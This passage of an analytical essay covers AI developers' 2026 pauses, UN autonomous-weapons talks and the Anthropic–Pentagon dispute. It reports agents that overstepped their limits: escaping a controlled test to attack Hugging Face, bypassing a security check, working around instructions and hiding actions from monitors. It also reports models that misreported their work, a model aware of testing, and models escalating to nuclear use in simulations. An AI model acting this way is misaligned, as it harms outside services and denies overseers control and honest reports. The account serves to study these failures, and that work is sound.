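The business that had lost only 18 dollars had sold nothing and probably just spent very little. Two others had made four sales each and were down 134 and 177 dollars. New businesses often lose money before they earn any, so we can't tell from these balances whether an agent is investing in future customers or wasting its owner's money.

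## What AI developers gave up for predictability in 2026

In 2026, the companies that build the most capable agents were repeatedly surprised by their models' behaviour. Several responded by pausing training or holding back a release, while their rivals were free to carry on. If competition leaves no room for choice, a company that does this should lose ground or soon stop doing it.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

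Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy, released on 24 February, dropped that commitment.

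Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what every developer does, so a company that pauses alone may fall behind without removing most of the danger. The new policy lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt itself separately from those it thinks the whole industry would need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

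Anthropic's explanation closely resembles the case of the director who would keep her predictable agent if every competitor had to do the same, but gives it up because they don't. If that is the whole explanation, competition determined the outcome of this trade-off.

Anthropic blamed its rivals when it dropped the pledge, but it may have had other reasons too. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for tool AI in 2011, supported the new policy from inside Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky thinks the old strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. If that view prevailed, Anthropic might have dropped the pledge even without rivals. People also disagreed about what such pledges had meant. In an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter quoted an earlier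 description of them that promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd if this came with an unstated condition that other companies delay too.

Anthropic had plenty of customers when it made the change. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, more than in all of 2025, according to the filed accounts in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). It was growing fast enough to have survived a delay, but it was growing because customers thought its models were among the best.

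### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In July OpenAI described pausing a model because it could work on its own for longer than the company's safeguards could follow. The model had disproved one of Paul Erdős's geometry conjectures, and OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model then misbehaved in ways that existing tests had not caught.

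In one case, OpenAI told the model to share its results only on an internal channel, but its benchmark's rules called for posting them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results publicly. In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, it bypassed the check and openly explained what it was doing.

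OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve of the result. The steel buyer's manager has the same problem when a series of small deals ties her firm to one supplier. Approving orders one at a time lets her predict each purchase but not their combined effect.

OpenAI paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on its failures, and trained it to remember instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can stop the model until a user reviews what it is doing. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access but did not say how long the pause had lasted.

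The model kept its long horizon. OpenAI paid for the monitor and accepted some needless interruptions in exchange for firmer limits on what the model could do. OpenAI lost no customers from the pause because the model wasn't on sale. A rival's model did benefit from the original failure. When another company tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same benchmark, the model used the posted method, with credit.

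However, an agent can persist for an hour while planning only its next attempt, so the case is better evidence about long periods without supervision than about foresight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 20 July, the day it published this account, OpenAI found that a different group of its agents had probably carried out a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack four days earlier. The agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

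METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored. In its technical report, OpenAI admitted that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI said it used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets out which capabilities require which safeguards.

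Security was another reason for OpenAI to slow down. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had "critical" hacking abilities, and it paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the model did have such abilities. OpenAI began releasing it two days later but limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

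Customers bore part of the burden of making agents more predictable. OpenAI warned that the new checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It also reported that in a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, calls Astra highly aware of when it is being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

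### Restraint at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. In mid-August it said it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this might put the two companies on different release schedules just as both prepared to go public.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. On 31 August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February, it had given up its promise to pause, but it still paused some of its work when it thought it had to.

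Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in September that the company had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to ETV Bharat, he mentioned the delay while implying that companies can hold back individually when they have reason to and don't need to slow down together. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can wait for income from AI models more easily than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

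### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found several ways out, which the company closed.

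Training then resumed without internet access, which makes one of the models' limits predictable if the restriction holds. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports reasons to doubt that it will. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

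Sales continued during the pause. OpenAI launched two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, in the same week, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). A pause in training mainly affects what a company can sell months later.

OpenAI came closer to giving up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, and Gangwar reports that the model was expected to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it did not reliably stay within its instructions. OpenAI said that the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

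The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November. Customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an update, depending on when in October the original would have appeared. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost.

OpenAI gained less predictability from the delay than one might expect. In the safety report Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.2 Astra may still report more honestly than the shelved model would have. But customers got an agent that was less dependable about reporting obstacles than the one they already had and, in some tests, better at evading monitors.

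### What restraint cost

| Decision | What went wrong | What the company gave up | For how long | Visible gain for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses its long-horizon model | It worked around restrictions during long tasks | Internal use | Not disclosed | None from the pause |
| OpenAI pauses training after Hugging Face | Agents attacked outside services | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | None |
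| OpenAI holds its largest run | Same incident | Progress on later versions of Astra | Until 28 August | None |
| Anthropic pauses riskier environments | Models had entered outside systems during tests | Some training and external evaluations | Several weeks | None clearly linked to it |
| OpenAI pauses again in September | A research model reached the internet | Training and internal use of its best models | 11 days | Anthropic released a model, probably finished already |
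| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | It exceeded its instructions and reported its work poorly | An October release | 17 to 47 days until the replacement | Google released several models meanwhile |

OpenAI's two training pauses totalled 25 days, which is short even for a fast-moving industry. If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, and the pauses stopped all progress, that length would be about 13 per cent shorter for OpenAI's agents than it would have been without them. The real loss was probably smaller, because much of the research continued.

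Release dates don't show that rivals took advantage. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, but it must have done nearly all the work beforehand. Google's run of releases that autumn came when GPT-6.1 Astra might otherwise have been on sale. Some customers may have chosen Google as a result, but the dates don't show how many.

Revenue is harder to interpret. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for three consecutive quarters as $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion, with the last figure coming from media reports. Its quarterly growth fell from about 147 per cent to 45 per cent. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue reportedly rose from over $40 billion in mid-August to near $70 billion at the end of September. The later figure comes from Axios, which cited unnamed sources.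 Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that OpenAI grew very quickly while pausing more conspicuously than Anthropic.

The revenue figures may not be comparable, however, because recurring revenue scales up a recent period to a full year, and companies can count it differently. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July, yet four times its reported third-quarter revenue is only $67 billion. Either its sales barely grew in August and September, or the two figures measure different things.

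Even with perfect accounts, it would be hard to say why one company grew faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's weaker quarter to problems with data retention in its Fable models, the unpopularity of several versions of Opus, and the quality of Astra, and mentions claims that demand dips in the summer. Astra was on sale for only the last four weeks of that quarter. None of these explanations involves either company's pauses. The revenue figures make it unlikely that restraint did OpenAI serious immediate harm, but they can't show whether it will lose customers next year because a model arrived late.

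Investors didn't obviously punish OpenAI either. In November it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, though in September it had reportedly hoped for about $1.4 trillion. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that some investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week in October. AI stocks were falling around the world at the time.

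### How much choice the companies had

OpenAI interrupted its most important training twice, scrapped a product, and by its own account still had the better model in November. This suggests that a leading company can show some restraint without falling behind, but only if the pauses went beyond what OpenAI would have done anyway to win. A company whose agents break into strangers' computers risks lawsuits, investigations and losing customers, so it has selfish reasons to stop and repair its test environment.

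Gan's model of racing laboratories gives a rough idea of how long such a pause could be. If the threshold in its main scenario is scaled down from a month to 11 days, a laboratory would pause if it expected that to cut the chance of catastrophe by at least about 3 percentage points. A laboratory that had just watched an AI model escape might well expect a cut that large, so even the laboratories in Gan's model might have paused as OpenAI did.

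A more cynical reading is that companies showed restraint only after public failures, and then only briefly. This fits the August pause well, since the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. It doesn't fit the long-horizon model or GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI found their faults in internal use and testing and held them back before any customer could complain. The claim that the restraint was brief is fairer, since the long-horizon model returned to limited use, the large training run restarted, and a more capable Astra replaced the one OpenAI had shelved. OpenAI added monitors and closed off internet access, but it kept building agents that could do more without help.

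Anthropic told investors much the same about its own plans. Its share registration statement, filed on 26 October, treats slowing down as something the whole industry must do, according to Mowshowitz. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company warns its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Companies list many unlikely dangers in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning by itself proves little. The claim about rivals matters more because it describes the strategy Anthropic is asking investors to fund.

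Shareholders would struggle to force Anthropic to go faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. But investors who think the company is too cautious can sell their shares. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicts that analysts may call Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI releases a more powerful product first.

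Anthropic's contracts for computing power may limit its choices more than its shareholders do. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that many of Anthropic's infrastructure costs are fixed while its customers pay for what they use, so the company will owe much of this money whether or not its sales grow. A two-week pause hardly matters on that scale, but a year-long pause could leave Anthropic paying for computers that it had expected a new generation of agents to fund. Anthropic chose to sign these contracts to keep up with its rivals, and each one makes a long pause harder to afford.

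## Military competition and autonomous weapons

States might feel even more pressure than companies to hand decisions to machines they can't predict, because falling behind in AI may mean losing a war rather than losing customers. But starting a war by mistake is also worse than losing a market, so the higher stakes strengthen the case for caution too.

Suppose a state's generals believe that letting weapons fire without human approval would lower their chance of losing a war by 10 percentage points, but would also create a 0.5 per cent chance each year of starting a war by accident. They count a defeat as a loss of 100 and an accidental war as a loss of 50. If they expect a 1 per cent chance each year that an enemy attacks, delegation reduces their expected annual loss from defeat by 0.1 but adds 0.25 from accidental war, so they should keep human approval. If the chance of attack rises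 to 10 per cent, the reduction is 1.0 and delegation becomes the better choice. Doubling both losses would not change either result. The pressure to delegate depends on how likely the generals think war is, and it will be strongest in a crisis. Accidents are also more likely in a crisis, but in this example they would have to become more than four times as likely before keeping human approval was the better choice again.

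Wars also test weapons much less often than markets test products. The steel buyers find out every year whose agent bought better, while an army may wait decades for a comparable test. Until then, it copies what seems to work in other countries' wars and prepares for what it thinks its enemies have. Fear of a rival's autonomous weapon can push an army to build its own, even if the rival's weapon doesn't work.

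### The argument from speed

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that when one side speeds up its decisions, the other has to go faster to keep up.

Suppose a warship detects a missile 20 kilometres away, flying at 700 metres a second. It will hit in about 29 seconds, and the ship must launch its interceptor at least 10 seconds before that, so the crew has about 19 seconds to decide. An officer who needs 12 seconds to check and approve a shot can stop one missile, but not two that arrive together. If the enemy's next missile flies twice as fast, the crew has about 4 seconds and the officer can't stop even one. For decades, navies have had guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically.

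Such a gun plans only a few seconds ahead and does one job in a small area, so its crew can predict its limits well even though nobody approves its shots. The argument from speed is strongest for weapons like this, which need hardly any foresight.

Far-sighted agents are more useful for planning a campaign, where officers have hours or days to read a plan. Gwern's argument about human delay also applies, because the staff may take a day to check a plan that a machine drafted in ten minutes. An army that skips the check can change its plans many times before its enemy has approved one. But it has to carry out plans that none of its officers understand, and a bad plan may do more harm than a delay.

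### When two fast systems meet

Scharre worries that fast systems could escalate a conflict in ways people struggle to control. He compares this to stock trading, where algorithms act within milliseconds and have caused "flash crashes", and asks whether there could be a "flash war". A stock exchange can pause trading and cancel some trades afterwards, but nobody can pause a fight between two armies or undo part of it.

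Suppose each side's system answers any attack with one 20 per cent stronger. After 20 responses, the attacks are about 38 times as strong as the first. The two governments have 20 hours to telephone each other if officers take an hour to approve each response, but only one minute if the systems respond every three seconds. Even if each commander could predict exactly how his own system would react, the result would still be a war that neither side wanted. Testing can't rule this out, because neither side can test its system against the enemy's real one. More foresight might help, since a system that anticipated the whole escalation could hold back at the start.

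Human delay can therefore be valuable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, to report an attack, but he correctly judged the warning to be a false alarm. According to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, relying too much on AI in military decisions could lead to unintended clashes and leave less room for diplomacy.

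Commanders also have selfish reasons to reject weapons they can't predict, which may break a ceasefire, reveal a position or hit their own side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy jet for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that armies may need to design and use autonomous weapons at human speed, and that users must understand both the weapon and the place where they use it. Human speed is easier to accept for a patrol drone than for the warship's gun, which would be useless if it were that slow. A commander who is about to lose may also accept a weapon he would have rejected in peacetime.

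### Unpredictable to the enemy

An army often wants to be unpredictable, but only to its enemy. Suppose a convoy can take one of two roads and the enemy can ambush only one. A convoy that always takes the northern road will be ambushed every time. If the commander chooses the road by tossing a coin, the convoy will be ambushed only half the time, and the commander will still know the route as soon as the coin lands.

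An AI plan that surprises the enemy because no person would have thought of it is harder to manage, since it will also surprise the commander unless he has time to read it first. The argument from speed matters most here because acting faster leaves him less time to read the plan.

Unpredictability can also weaken a threat. A threat, like a bargainer's fixed rules, works only if the other side expects whoever made it to follow through. Some strategists have argued that a leader who seems irrational can frighten opponents into backing down, and one recent study of language models offers a small test of that idea.

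### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced the action it intended to take and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and told only that model that this was an accident.

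| Model | Actions that matched its announcement | Turns in which it treated unpredictability as a strategy | Games won against other models | Games in which it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72–75% | 14% | 8 of 12 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72–75% | 0% | 6 of 12 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 29% | 4 of 12 | 79% |

Gemini was the hardest to predict and won least often. This is only weak evidence that unpredictability doesn't help, because there were just three models and they differ in many ways. In the simulation, one of the two leaders was described as unpredictable, so some of Gemini's output about the value of unpredictability may come from the role it was playing.

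Claude did better by being unpredictable only when the stakes were high. At low levels of conflict, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. Once nuclear weapons were in play, it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted.

GPT-5.2's record should worry a commander more. In games without a deadline it was cautious, rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline it used nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. An owner who had watched it only in games without a deadline would have badly mispredicted its behavior in the others, as its opponents did. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, when Gemini had forecast that it would go no further than conventional forces. An accident then turned the attack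 into all-out nuclear war. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

Threats rarely led opponents to de-escalate. They did so only 25 per cent of the time after a move at the nuclear level, and no model ever made a concession. But every game had a winner, and a model that gave up territory moved closer to defeat, whereas real leaders can prefer a compromise in which nobody wins.

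Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues measured consistency more directly in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the countries and wording to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to eight models five times. On questions about escalation, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others.

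Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that makes models choose their words partly at random. A military user could lower this setting, which would make the answers more consistent but not necessarily safer. A newer Gemini model was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

The two studies differ widely on how readily models use nuclear weapons. No model chose nuclear use in more than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation questions, but each of Payne's models used nuclear weapons in most of its games. A model has more chances to escalate in a long game than in a single question. Because the results depend so much on the test, they are weak evidence of how a model would behave in a real headquarters, with secret intelligence, standing orders and officers who can overrule it.

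No government is known to have put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues. Language models may still influence which options leaders see. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, predicts that political leaders will keep making the strategic decisions but will get their information and options from commanders who share decisions with computers.

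### The Red Cross proposal

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, called on states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* defines these as weapons designed or used so that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, gave their indiscriminate effects as a main reason for the ban (Defense One, 2021). The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to strictly regulate the rest.

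The word "sufficiently" matters because a ban on every weapon whose actions people can't predict would cover all autonomous weapons. In a later position paper, the ICRC (2026) says that the user of any autonomous weapon can't determine in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The proposed ban therefore makes more sense as a rule about outcomes and limits.

Suppose a drone hunts for tanks and mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a tank. If it watches a road that 200 civilian vehicles use each hour, it has a 33 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in two hours. Over two days, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. A commander can make the outcome much more predictable by recalling the drone after two hours, without knowing anything about how it recognises tanks. If the drone carries only one warhead, the commander knows it can hit at most one wrong vehicle.

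These limits also make foresight less valuable, since a drone that must land after two hours has little use for a plan that takes a week. But the error rate of one in 1,000 comes from tests, and it may not hold once the enemy starts disguising tanks as lorries.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Existing law applies to these weapons, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

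A group of government experts spent three years drafting elements of an agreement. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), prohibits the use of lethal autonomous weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require. The draft requires states to take this ban into account when they design, develop and use weapons. The ban is still narrower than the ICRC's proposal, because it doesn't require that anyone be able to explain the effects. A government could also argue that the ban adds nothing to existing law.

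Under other, more specific parts of the draft, states are to limit a weapon's targets, area, running time and number of attacks. A weapon also shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the operation. This last restriction would constrain a far-sighted agent more directly than the limits on time and area, because such an agent might find that a different mission served its goal better.

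Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the group's chair took observers through his team's changes to the text in January. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that delegations discussing the draft in March stressed the urgent need for strong international rules to uphold human control.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the chair says the agreed elements still included a requirement that people can understand the weapons' anticipated effects. Austria complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions, said the weapons had "big advantages", and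 wanted each state to decide how to keep them under human control. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* reports that the United States also preferred national guidelines and sought flexibility on human judgment. Another United Nations transcript shows that Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

The review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's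 *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again urged states to ban unpredictable weapons.

Russia says it wants autonomous weapons for their advantages, which doesn't fit the idea that states reluctantly give up predictability because their rivals do, though a state that feared falling behind might say the same. Ukraine fits the idea better, since it was among the countries that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cites The Guardian. A country at war can want a rule that also binds its enemy and still build autonomous weapons while no such rule exists.

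Even a binding treaty would be hard to enforce. A drone looks the same from outside whether or not it waits for a person's approval before attacking, and an army could change that setting with a software update. The United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on AI, which gives them another place to discuss limits on autonomous weapons but doesn't commit either country to accept any.

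### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

American policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may be able to meet that standard by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use a weapon, then letting it pick the individual targets. The directive also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops or fields them. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon room to delegate more as it becomes more confident in its own weapons or more worried about its enemies' weapons.

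In 2026 the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over how much it could delegate to Claude. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the model for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models weren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action.

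Anthropic and the Pentagon had been negotiating a $200 million contract, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports. When their dispute became public, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for companies that might expose military systems to infiltration or sabotage. Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation that month, and in August she ruled that it was "illegal and baseless", according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026).

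Anthropic lost a second case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. This case concerned a separate designation under a broader law. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a partisan commentary that quotes Bloomberg Law, the majority found that the Pentagon didn't need to show malicious intent and could reasonably worry that software with built-in restrictions might fail during a lawful mission. PJ Media also reports that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. Lin's earlier ruling appeared to remain in force.

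Anthropic and the Pentagon were both complaining about unpredictability. Anthropic feared that Claude would attack the wrong targets, while the Pentagon feared that it would refuse to help even when the target was correct. The Pentagon's complaint supports the view that commanders reject systems they can't rely on, but the Pentagon responded by demanding fewer limits. Removing the restrictions might make Claude more likely to carry out an order, but it wouldn't make Claude better at identifying targets.

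Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation. Its revenue still kept growing quickly, and the disputed contract was worth only about 1 per cent of what it reportedly earned in the third quarter. A smaller company that depended on military customers would have found it much harder to refuse.

Claude was so deeply embedded in the Pentagon's systems that the military was still using it in March, in the bombing campaign in Iran, The Week reports. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Lin's August order left the Pentagon free to drop Claude and choose another supplier. It isn't clear how much of the work has since gone to a competitor. If a competitor takes the work on the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic's refusal will have changed which company supplies the model, but not what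 the military may use it for.
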